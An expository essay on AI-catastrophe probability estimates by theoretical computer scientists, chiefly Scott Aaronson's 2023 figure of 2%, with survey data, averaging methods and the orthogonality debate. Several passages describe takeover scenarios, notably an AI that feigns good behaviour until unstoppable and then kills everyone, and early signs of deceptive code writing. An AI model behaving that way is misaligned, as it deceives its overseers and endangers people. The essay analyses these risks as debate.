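# Theoretical computer scientists' estimates of AI catastrophe and the five-worlds scheme

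## Who the estimators are and what their terms mean

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Since 2023 a few people from this field, most of whom have worked inside an AI company, have publicly estimated how likely artificial intelligence is to end in catastrophe. The best known is Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, who in 2023 put the chance of human extinction at about 2%. He and Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist and cryptographer, also wrote a scheme that sorts the possible outcomes of AI into five "worlds". Paul Christiano, also from this field, has given figures many times higher. Another member of the group is Moshe Vardi, a logician who has had a university career.

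These numbers are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers that people attribute to AI, lists Christiano at 46%, which is 23 times Aaronson's figure. Part of that gap is disagreement about the facts, but the two men were also answering different questions.

### From complexity theory to AI companies

Complexity theorists study how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson explained the field's central distinction, between the classes P and NP, in The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson* in late 2023. P contains the problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, such as testing whether a number is prime. NP has a weaker requirement, that a solution be quick to check, however long it took to find. Solving a sudoku puzzle and splitting a large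 number into its prime factors are both in NP. Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This is the P versus NP question, one of the great open problems of mathematics.

Cryptographers use hard problems to protect information. For example, an eavesdropper could read a credit card number typed into a website if he could factor a large enough number. No one has found a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer, but no one has proved that there isn't one. Cryptographers therefore state their assumptions exactly and prove what follows from them.

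None of this has much to do with training neural networks, and when OpenAI approached Aaronson in the spring of 2022, he first asked why the company wanted him. The people who wrote to him read his blog. They argued that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, had only just become a field where anyone could make progress, and that it still lacked the right questions and mathematical models. Aaronson had known the people who worry about superintelligent AI since about 2006. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had kept his distance because a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data to show researchers when they are wrong. Alignment had neither at first, but by 2022 large language models were supplying the data.

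Aaronson's main project at OpenAI, a watermark for text written by language models, illustrates what a theorist can add. A language model often has several possible next words that are about equally good. The watermark chooses among them by a pseudorandom rule that looks like chance to a reader but favours words that raise a score the company can compute afterwards. If a long enough text has a high score, it almost certainly came from the model. This problem is well defined and its answer can be checked. Aaronson told The Texas Orator that his managers really wanted "a mathematical definition of what it means for AI to love humanity", which he found harder to make progress on. Neither task produces a probability that AI will kill everyone. Aaronson told Filan that he cannot predict even his own area of quantum computing a few years ahead.

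### Four careers

Aaronson's own page says that he holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center, and that he was on leave at OpenAI for the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2004 and taught at MIT from 2007 to 2016, according to his CV (Aaronson, 2024). In autumn 2026 he is teaching a course on AI alignment theory.

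Barak is a professor at Harvard who has worked on computational complexity, algorithms, cryptography and quantum computing. He and Sanjeev Arora wrote a standard graduate textbook on complexity. According to his CV, he joined OpenAI in January 2024. He works there on alignment and safety, and since autumn 2025 he has split his time between OpenAI and Harvard.

Christiano completed his doctorate with Berkeley's theory group in 2017. His subject was statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he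 joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He remains in government as a senior adviser and recuses himself there from all matters involving OpenAI.

Vardi is a University Professor at Rice University. He applies mathematical logic to database theory and to verification, which means proving that hardware or software does what its designers specified. He managed a research department at IBM before he moved to Rice in 1993, has won the Gödel Prize and the Knuth Prize, and edited *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the computing profession, for a decade. Academia Europaea's biography, *Moshe Y. Vardi*, lists no post at an AI laboratory. The other three have all worked for OpenAI, and Barak still does, which raises the question of whether their ties to the company influence their estimates.

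### What "doom" covers

*Extinction* here means the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. AI could also contribute to extinction without a takeover, for example by helping a terrorist design a virus that kills everyone.

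*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, but people mean different things by catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as the probability of an existential catastrophe, noting that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

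A *misaligned* AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be kind.

An invented forecaster, Ines, shows how much the wording matters. She thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds powerful AI (AI that outdoes people at nearly all work) by 2100, and a 40% chance that it happens by 2040. If somebody does build it, she sees three ways for things to go permanently wrong:

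- AI takes over and everyone dies: 5%.
- AI takes over and people survive without power: 20%.
- People stay in charge, but a small group uses AI to rule for good: 20%.

She expects any disaster to follow soon after powerful AI arrives, and she thinks the odds are the same whenever that is. Without changing her mind, she can give three different estimates. She puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at 2%, which is a 40% chance of powerful AI by then times a 5% chance that it kills everyone. She puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 20%, which is an 80% chance of powerful AI by then times a 25% chance that it takes over. She puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 45% if somebody builds powerful AI.

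| Event | If somebody builds powerful AI | By 2100 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| AI takeover | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe | 45% | 36% | 18% |

The choice of event affects Ines's answer most, changing it by a factor of nine, while the date and the condition together change it by a factor of two and a half. For someone who gave powerful AI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2040, the condition would matter more than the event, because removing the condition would divide each of their conditional answers by twenty.

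An estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on the period it covers. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so he must think the annual risk rises, to roughly 6% in each of the two later years.

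Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much an estimate can depend on its condition and its date. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people then alive die within five years. Assuming slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming progress by 2030 rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans, the median was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The highest of these figures is 125 times the lowest, although the panel and the type of event were the same. The 2% figure equals Aaronson's number but refers to a different event, since a catastrophe on that scale could leave billions alive.

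Estimates can also depend on what people do about the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks regulation is likely.

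### What AI researchers at large answer

People usually compare individual estimates with a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked them how likely it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 replies. A version of the question with a 100-year limit had the same median and a mean of 14.4%, which is the mean people usually quote. In both versions, a minority with very high answers pulls the mean to about three times the median. Because the question includes permanent loss of power as well as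 extinction, its 5% covers a wider range of outcomes than Aaronson's 2%.

The newest round that asked the same question dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the version without a time limit. The median doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. The doubling probably overstates the change, because 51% of respondents across all versions of the question answered 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The lower quartile is 1% and the upper quartile 25%, a wide spread that led Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, to conclude that the field cannot agree on anything.

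These figures are uncertain for several reasons. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also predate all the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Finally, the group's answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers implied a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098.

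At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, an audience that already cared about the subject answered a near-copy of the 2023 question before the talks began. Their mean was 50.5%, different again from the other samples. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a later poll favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

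### September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, such estimates circulated mostly among specialists. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

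Shendruk correctly objected that no data support such a figure, and the forecasters mostly admit this. Christiano wrote in the same footnote that his percentages are subjective beliefs and do not come from a model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own range is 10–20%, has called all such estimates gut feeling. Even so, these estimates can be misreported. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later changed it to "by 2030". The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade", while the article itself keeps Hubinger's wording. Both errors shorten a ten-year forecast to about four years without changing the 10%.

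## Scott Aaronson's 2% estimate of 2023

In 2023 Aaronson used the 2% figure for three different things, though people usually quote it as a single forecast. In February it was a level of risk he would accept. In March it was the chance that the race to build generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) would play a central part in human extinction. In December he applied it to one kind of disaster, in which a superintelligent machine kills everyone while pursuing a pointless goal.

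### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology. Within days it produced declarations of love for a New York Times reporter and arguments that his wife could not love him the same way. Aaronson was then on leave at OpenAI, and people wrote to tell him that the company was risking humanity's future. He replied in *Should GPT exist?* that he wanted such systems to stay in use, at least for now. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. He also worried that if experts called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would learn to ignore warnings about AI.

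A central reason, though, was curiosity. He supposed that a language model clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove theorems that people cannot. It might settle P versus NP, or explain what came before the Big Bang, and he asked his readers to admit that they would like to find out. He coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. The name refers to the scholar of German legend who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

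A Faust parameter is a preference about risk, so someone with the same one could believe that the real danger from AI is 50% and want to ban it, or that it is one in a million and not worry. The definition does not mention AI. It also assumes that the answers are certain to arrive, which no one can promise. If there were only an even chance that AI would provide them, the same preferences would justify a risk of about 1%. Even 2% is a large risk. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 2% chance of it amounts on average to 160 million deaths in a population of 8 billion.

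Readers understandably took the number for a forecast anyway. Aaronson wanted to go ahead, and a Faust parameter of 2% supports that only if the actual risk is below 2%. In the second comment under the post, a reader called his position inconsistent for this reason. The reader did not see how anyone could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 30%, and asked Aaronson for an explicit lower bound. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly surveys of AI news, said he would accept substantially more than 2% for such a prize, but complained that Aaronson had given no reason to think the risk was that low.

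### The forecast of March 2023

Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* about two weeks later. He had just visited the San Francisco Bay Area, where his rationalist friends kept asking why he wasn't more frightened. (The rationalists are a loose, largely online community whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities and often worry a great deal about AI.) He first pointed out that he had never said he put the risk at 2%. He also warned that any probability he gave might rest on other subjective probabilities, and those in the end on made-up numbers. He then estimated a chance of around 2% that the generative AI race, which he dated from 2016 or 2017, would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity".

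Aaronson did not explain why his 2% estimate matched his Faust parameter. Perhaps he kept the figure that people already associated with him.

The forecast has no deadline and is not conditional on anybody building powerful AI. Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that AI would transform civilisation as a set of tools that could no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. He put no number on that possibility, but it affects how to read his 2%. If there were a 50% chance that AI would ever become more than a tool, and only such AI were dangerous, his 2% would imply a 4% risk once that happened. If the chance were 20%, the risk would be 10%.

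In the same passage, Aaronson gave a similar or perhaps higher probability to the race being a central cause of humanity's survival. Given both estimates, he favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution. He thought humanity faced many threats besides AI. Even before the recent advances, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2% because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems.

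But these dangers are much more likely to ruin civilisation than to kill everyone, which weakens his comparison. If "saving humanity" includes preventing a collapse that many people would survive, then he was weighing a 2% chance that everyone dies against a similar chance of preventing something less bad. If it means only preventing extinction, the two outcomes are comparable, but the risk of extinction from other causes would have to be at least 2%, and he gave no figure for that.

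### The version of December 2023

Nine months later, some rationalists were mocking Aaronson online for having said in 2009 that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. They also disliked his 2% estimate. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson answered by quoting a comment he had left the week before on the blog of Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist writer. He wrote that he had once given about 2% to the "classic AGI-doom paperclip-maximizer-like scenario", but that he had a "much higher" probability for an existential catastrophe in which AI was causally involved in some way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the world, including people, as raw material.

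In March he had made a broader forecast, covering any extinction in which the AI race is a central cause. It would include extinction in an all-out war between two states over which of them leads in AI, which is not a paperclip-maximizer scenario. If both figures are exactly 2%, all the other routes from the AI race to extinction must have a combined probability of almost zero. That is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's remark in the same post that the paperclip maximizer is one class of scenario among many.

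Rounding might explain part of the discrepancy. "Around 2%" could be 2.4% in March and 1.6% in December, which would leave nearly a percentage point for everything else. More likely, Aaronson was loosely summarising his earlier statement in December. The March wording is better to cite for human extinction because he chose it carefully to answer what he called the directly relevant question.

| Date (2023) | What the number refers to | Figure |
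|---|---|---|
| February | Risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions | As high as 2% |
| March | The generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction | About 2% |
| March | The generative AI race plays a central causal role in saving humanity | Similar, maybe higher |
| March | Existential catastrophe in the coming century, as he saw it before AI | Far above 2% |
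| December | A paperclip-maximizer scenario | About 2% |
| December | Existential catastrophe in which AI is causally involved in some way | "Much higher" than 2% |

### When is a catastrophe AI's doing?

Aaronson is careful about the wording because he expects AI to play a part in whatever happens to civilisation from this decade on, including anything that destroys it. He argued in March that AI has not reduced the older dangers and that the upheaval it brings may increase them. On this view, the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI is nearly the same as the chance of any existential catastrophe, but the chance of one in which AI is the only cause worth mentioning is far smaller. Most of what people want to know lies between those two, and the answer there depends on how large a causal role AI must have to count.

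Aaronson used the American election of 2016 as an example, asking whether AI had already caused the downfall of American democracy. Donald Trump might never have won without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which chooses what each user sees, and by 2023 many people would have classed the United States as a failing or teetering democracy. But most of them would not have called the algorithm the most important factor in Trump's rise.

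Two people could agree on every fact about that election and still disagree about whether Facebook caused the result. One might ask whether Trump would have lost without the algorithm. In a close election, many things pass that test, including a candidate's travel schedule and the timing of a news story. The other might ask which factor moved the most votes, and that was probably not the algorithm. Aaronson imagined the same argument on humanity's last day, with one article blaming capitalism instead of AI and another asking whether a president, Kim Jong Un or an AI adviser had decided to launch the missiles. He thought the answer would still be unclear.

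The wording of actual questions and answers supports his point. In a 2023 interview, Filan asked whether Aaronson saw AI "causing or being involved in a really important way in" existential risk soon, and the two parts of that question could have very different answers. In December Aaronson invited readers to post their own p(doom), as long as they defined it. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist and friend of Aaronson's, put the chance that AI would be the primary driver of some apocalyptic scenario within 200 years at less than 1%. That is lower than Aaronson's March figure, even though an apocalyptic scenario need not kill everyone. But "primary driver" is a stricter test than "central causal role", so it is hard to tell how much the two men disagree.

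This argument counts against careless comparisons of p(doom). It applies less to the paperclip scenario, where the cause would be clear, so it gives no reason to think that scenario unlikely.

People can decide what to do about AI without settling the causes, by comparing the total risk in a world with AI to the total risk in a world without it. Aaronson's March figures come close to such a comparison. The race adds about 2% and AI takes away about 2% or more, which leaves total risk about the same or slightly lower. But this comparison leaves out the option Mowshowitz wanted, a delay until the odds improved, which might remove some of the added 2% while keeping most of the benefit.

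### The geometric mean

In December Aaronson also explained where his number had come from. By what he called a rigorous Bayesian methodology, he had taken the geometric mean of about 50%, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which all his other friends might consider sane if he could get them to entertain the question at all. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

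√(0.5 × 0.001) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%

Aaronson said the method ensured that both camps would sneer at him equally. In one sense he was right, since 2.2% is about 22 times smaller than 50% and about 22 times larger than 0.1%. He was joking, and he gave the explanation nine months after the number, so he probably didn't reach it that way. But forecasters do average the estimates of people who disagree, and his two inputs are a good test of how much the choice of averaging method matters.

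The ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%. This is the right estimate for someone who is sure that one of the two camps is correct and thinks each is equally likely to be. To reach 2% this way, that person would have to give the rationalists only about a 4% chance of being correct.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1, and 0.1% is odds of about 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.0316, which converts back to a probability of 3.1%. This method also avoids a flaw in the one Aaronson joked about. If he had asked his friends for the chance that humanity survives, their answers would have been 50% and 99.9%, with a geometric mean of 70.7%. That and the 2.2% for doom add up to about 73%, when they should add up to 100%. The odds method gives 3.1% for doom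 and 96.9% for survival, whichever question he asks.

The same two opinions, 50% and 0.1%, yield 2.2%, 3.1% or 25%, depending on the type of average. The inputs are just as uncertain. Aaronson wrote that the rationalists' figures tend to range from 10% to 95%, and using those in place of the 50% gives geometric means of 1.0% and 3.1%. If his other friends had said 1% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have been 7.1%, and if they had said 0.01%, it would have been 0.7%. The ordinary average would have stayed at about 25% in both cases, because it depends almost entirely on the high estimate. High estimates have the same effect on averages in the surveys of AI researchers.

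These averages summarise the opinions of two groups whose figures differ by a factor of 500, and contain no information about AI. To improve on them, Aaronson would need a reason to trust one group more than the other. Past forecasts would normally provide that reason, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

### What Mowshowitz and Alexander objected to

Alexander objected to the bargain by likening new technologies to a series of bets that civilisation makes. He drew on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of their money gamblers should stake when the odds favour them. Under this rule, gamblers never stake everything if they could lose, because losing would leave them nothing to bet with. Most technologies are good bets because civilisation can recover if they fail, but it might not recover from a failure with superintelligent AI.

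A civilisation that accepted a 2% risk of ruin every time someone offered it a great prize would have about a 50% chance of surviving 34 such bargains and a 36% chance of surviving 50. A Faust parameter of 2% is therefore much easier to defend for a single bargain than as a general policy.

The best answer to Alexander is Aaronson's estimate that AI might save humanity. A civilisation that turns down AI still faces nuclear war and climate change, whereas a gambler who does not bet keeps his money. Mowshowitz agreed that whether AI might save humanity was the right question. He thought 2% was a reasonable or low estimate of the chance that AI would prevent some other catastrophe, provided it did not kill everyone itself. He also thought Alexander and Aaronson would both refuse the bet at a 10% risk of ruin and take it at 1%, and so disagreed mainly about the size of the risk.

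Mowshowitz thought Aaronson was badly wrong about this. He did not consider even 1% a reasonable probability that, if somebody builds AGI before 2050, everyone dies as a result before 2050. Aaronson's case for a low figure relied partly on doubting that a very intelligent system would hold on to a pointless goal. Mowshowitz said that even if he accepted all of Aaronson's case, he would still see maybe a 25% chance that an AI from the current race, once it existed, would play a central role in human extinction.

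Mowshowitz noticed that part of the gap came from the wording. His 25% assumes that the AI exists, and Aaronson's 2% does not. For the two figures to agree, the chance of anybody building such a system would have to be only 8%. Aaronson never publicly gave an estimate that low, and in December he regretted having placed the burden of proof only on people who predict dramatic change. Most of the gap is therefore a real disagreement. But neither figure has much support. Mowshowitz justified his by saying that a great many things could still go catastrophically wrong, and he called the world he was imagining weird and alien.

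Later in March 2023 Alexander put his own estimate at about 33% and listed other people's. The lowest was Aaronson's 2%, and the highest was over 90%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The listed figures did not all refer to the same event. In December, Aaronson posted a comment on Alexander's blog "to set the record straight", correcting his own entry.

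### Since 2023

Aaronson seems to have given no new figure since then. He was already wary of large pronouncements within weeks of the March post. Around 1 April 2023, he wrote in *Quips are what I've got* that he had no belief system for deciding questions as big as whether to pause AI, and that anyone who disliked the post could treat it as an April Fools' joke. That spring he recorded his interview with Filan, which he described in *AI safety* as probably closer to his current views than anything else he had said or written, which would include the post with the 2%. In December he wondered whether it would be wisest to admit that he was no forecaster and consistently refuse to make predictions, instead of letting people talk him into ones he would regret.

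Aaronson has since come close to refusing to give an estimate. In an early 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he reported that some of his friends were more than 90% confident of disaster and that few of them said less than 10%. He then described two other futures that he thought smart people took seriously, one in which progress fizzles and one in which AI far surpasses people without turning on them. He did not give a probability for either.

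In February 2026, Aaronson hosted a talk in Austin by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Aaronson (2026) announced the talk without giving an estimate of his own. He may have given a newer number in an interview or a comment thread, but unless one is found, the 2% is evidence of what he thought in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

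## Aaronson's argument that knowledge improves goals

Aaronson's estimate was low partly because, in March 2023, he thought a being clever enough to take over the world would probably be too wise to ruin it for something pointless. Three and a half years later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) conceded that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He did not return there to his view linking intelligence and wisdom, which has faced both new evidence and old objections since 2023.

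In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the post with the 2% forecast, Aaronson argued mainly against the orthogonality thesis. The fear he was answering depends on that thesis. In this scenario, a paperclip maximizer deceives people by behaving well until nobody can stop it. It then kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their blood contains iron it could use.

### Nerds and bullies

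Aaronson began with his feelings, which he labelled as such. He restated the fear of AI in terms a medieval peasant could understand: an alien will soon be much cleverer than us, its friendliness so far proves nothing, and we must either shackle it or destroy it. This reminded him of school bullies who pick on clever children, and of regimes that sent intellectuals to the fields or murdered Jews. As a child he had fought schools that held him back and boys who picked on him, and he escaped both by dropping out of high school and starting college at 15. As an adult he sought out friends who were cleverer than he was. Now his friends were asking him to fear a mind for being alien and clever, before it had harmed anyone. He wrote that he didn't yet know whose side he would take in a war between humans and such a mind.

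Aaronson's motive isn't bad, and a bad motive would not make his argument wrong. But his comparison with bullying contains a moral claim, that it is wrong to move against a mind because of what it might do. A commenter, dankane, replied that people could simply choose not to build the mind, which is more like a couple deciding not to have children than like bullying a child who exists. Aaronson agreed that this was less bad but said it still seemed bad to him. Later in the thread he wholeheartedly endorsed the right of every person and company to refrain from creating a superintelligence. That leaves little of the moral claim, since nobody had built a superintelligence in 2023 and the question was whether anybody should.

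### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

Aaronson distinguished two versions of the orthogonality thesis. One claims only that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible. When Yudkowsky pointed him to a standard write-up of the thesis in the comments, Aaronson replied that he was fully on board if it claimed no more than that possibility. The practical version says that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds people are likely to build. Aaronson rejected this version because he thought the two were related in such minds. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, a play on "orthogonal", which describes lines that meet at a right angle.

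The name is a joke, but statisticians can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle. At 90 degrees the correlation is zero, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5. At 80 degrees it is about 0.17, which would mean that differences in intelligence account for only about 3% of the differences in how good minds' goals are. Aaronson didn't say how large his angle was. An angle of 80 degrees would make the practical thesis false but offer almost no protection against a bad superintelligence.

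Aaronson's evidence was that it normally takes effort to separate intelligence from good goals. He acknowledged that some people with an IQ of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin, but he thought something normally has to cause that separation. The example seems to me to count against him, because nobody sets out to turn a scholar into an addict. The drug acts on the brain's reward system, and the scholar's goals change as a side effect. AI companies design the reward system themselves and could get it wrong without meaning to. A commenter called Christopher made the related point that ChatGPT likes morality because its makers trained it to, and that a system without that training would end up moral only by a great mathematical coincidence.

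### Does education improve goals?

Aaronson argued mainly from the effect of education on people. If the practical thesis were true, he reasoned, education would be good only for those who already shared your values, and you should prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. He believed that education makes people better, so he could not accept the thesis. He admitted exceptions, and thought the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear engineer, had never learned how to build a bomb. But he wrote that, on the whole, learning had widened people's sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women.

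He also found it odd that the machine in the paperclip story would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human to deceive humanity, but would never use that understanding to question its own purpose. He accepted that this was possible but denied that it was trivial. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay against what its author saw as a growing consensus among effective altruists, opens with Aaronson's line about education.

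Joshua Zelinsky pointed out in the comments that the premise can be true of people and the conclusion still false of machines. Education may well improve people because human brains tend to move toward decent values as they learn more. Someone can believe this and send their children to school without expecting the same of a neural network.

Yudkowsky made the same objection in more depth. All of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. A paperclip maximizer might well reflect on itself, he wrote, but there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection". A fixpoint here is a set of values that a mind still approves of after examining it by its own standards. For example, a person who cares about her family might ask why strangers should matter less, find no good reason, and start to care about strangers too. A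 paperclip maximizer would ask whether wanting paperclips is the best way to get more of them, find that it is, and keep its goal. Reading the same books as she has would not change that goal, because nothing in them would count, by its standards, as a reason to want something else.

Aaronson replied that his evidence did come from humans, especially himself, since he was introspecting and blogging rather than proving theorems or running experiments. He was a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AIs by sitting and thinking. Dankane asked why, in that case, Aaronson's own introspection should make him confident. Aaronson said that he wasn't confident, and that his analogies were just enough to lower his probability that AI destroys the world to a level he couldn't compare with the probability that AI saves it. Dankane still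 couldn't see how this got anyone near 98% confidence, and I think he was right. If nobody can learn much about future minds by thinking about them, the estimate should be a wide range of probabilities, and 2% is near one end of it. Doubt about goals can't justify so low a figure without another major reason, such as a good chance that AI never becomes more than a tool.

Tom Bouely, another commenter, thought the premise failed even for people. He cited Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who made major contributions to biology and statistics and were founding advocates of eugenics; Fritz Haber, who used his knowledge of chemistry to make chlorine gas into a weapon; and the many brilliant professors who exploit their students. Aaronson answered that kindliness, in his experience, has no correlation at all with education or intelligence, but that the ability to make morally justified decisions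 in unfamiliar situations does correlate with them.

This answer concedes a lot, because the problem with the paperclip maximizer is that it doesn't care what happens to people, and caring is much closer to kindliness than to good judgement. An AI could be excellent at working out the right thing to do in a situation nobody has met before and still have no inclination to do it.

### The Second World War as a test

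Aaronson called the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had the better scientists, many of them Jewish, and philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. The professors who became Nazis were mostly second-raters, he wrote, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The more moral side won, partly because its morals attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. He said this was perhaps his best reason for optimism about the world.

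A commenter called Noah agreed that American science had gained from the people who fled Europe, but objected that the Red Army had done by far the largest share of the fighting against Germany. Stalin had purged intellectuals on an enormous scale, yet the Soviet Union came out of the war with a new empire in Eastern Europe. One of the war's main winners therefore does not fit Aaronson's argument, and the war is only one case.

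Even if Aaronson is right about the war, his example shows goodness leading to intelligence, because decent societies attract clever people who then help them win. His argument needs the reverse, since the orthogonality debate is about whether intelligence leads to goodness, and a lone AI system doesn't have to attract anyone. The closest parallel would be that responsible AI companies recruit better researchers than reckless ones. That may be true and would certainly help, but it wouldn't make the AI systems any kinder.

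### Minds without a single goal

In the last part of his argument, which was about the technology, Aaronson asked what ChatGPT's goal is. It could be to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next word with as little error as possible, both, or neither. Future AIs might also have partial goals, or goals that shift. He told Yudkowsky that he expected superintelligences to be more like GPT than like a paperclip maximizer, and to learn what they ought to do in the same process by which they learn about the world. Barak agreed in the comments that there was no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue one goal obsessively, and doubted that AIs could deceive people perfectly.

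Aaronson added that he was enough of a moral realist to think that an AI whose goals included pursuing wisdom would not kill people for their iron. A moral realist believes that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, so a wise enough mind could discover which.

But a mind with many goals isn't necessarily safe, because its safety depends on whether those goals include wisdom or concern for people. In his comment, Yudkowsky had already allowed for a machine that maximises a strange and complicated set of things, none of which is goodness. Someone writing as raginrayguns brought up Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which Martians may or may not blow up the Earth for reasons close to matters of taste.

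Commercial pressure also pushes AI toward pursuing goals. In Filan's interview, recorded around the same time, Aaronson described GPT as an improv artist that will play any role. It can write a speech for a New Zealand minister who is secretly an Australian spy, but it does not want Australia to win. He predicted that such systems would become more agentic, meaning better able to carry out tasks on their own, because people would find them more useful that way. He said this worried him somewhat.

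### Orthodox and Reform

Filan asked Aaronson about a blog post in which he had called his own position "Reform" AI alignment. The name, like "Orthodox" for the position of Yudkowsky and his allies, comes from the branches of Judaism. The two sides disagreed about goals, but much of their disagreement was about speed.

In the Orthodox story, an AI behaves perfectly until it can win, then strikes. Aaronson agreed that in that case "it sounds like we're doomed", and research would be pointless. He thought it more plausible that AIs would learn to deceive gradually, as they learned everything else, so people would meet bad liars long before good ones. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it produced code with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson judged it about as good at deceit as a preschooler.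 He compared developing AI to turning the tap of an old shower, where nothing happens for a while and the water may then go from freezing to scalding. He thought it sensible to turn the tap until you feel some heat, and then go slowly.

He objected to Orthodox politics as well. He had long kept away from a movement that wanted a small group of rational people to work out the answer in secret. He said that secrecy lets mistakes fester and that the public would never accept a private club deciding its future.

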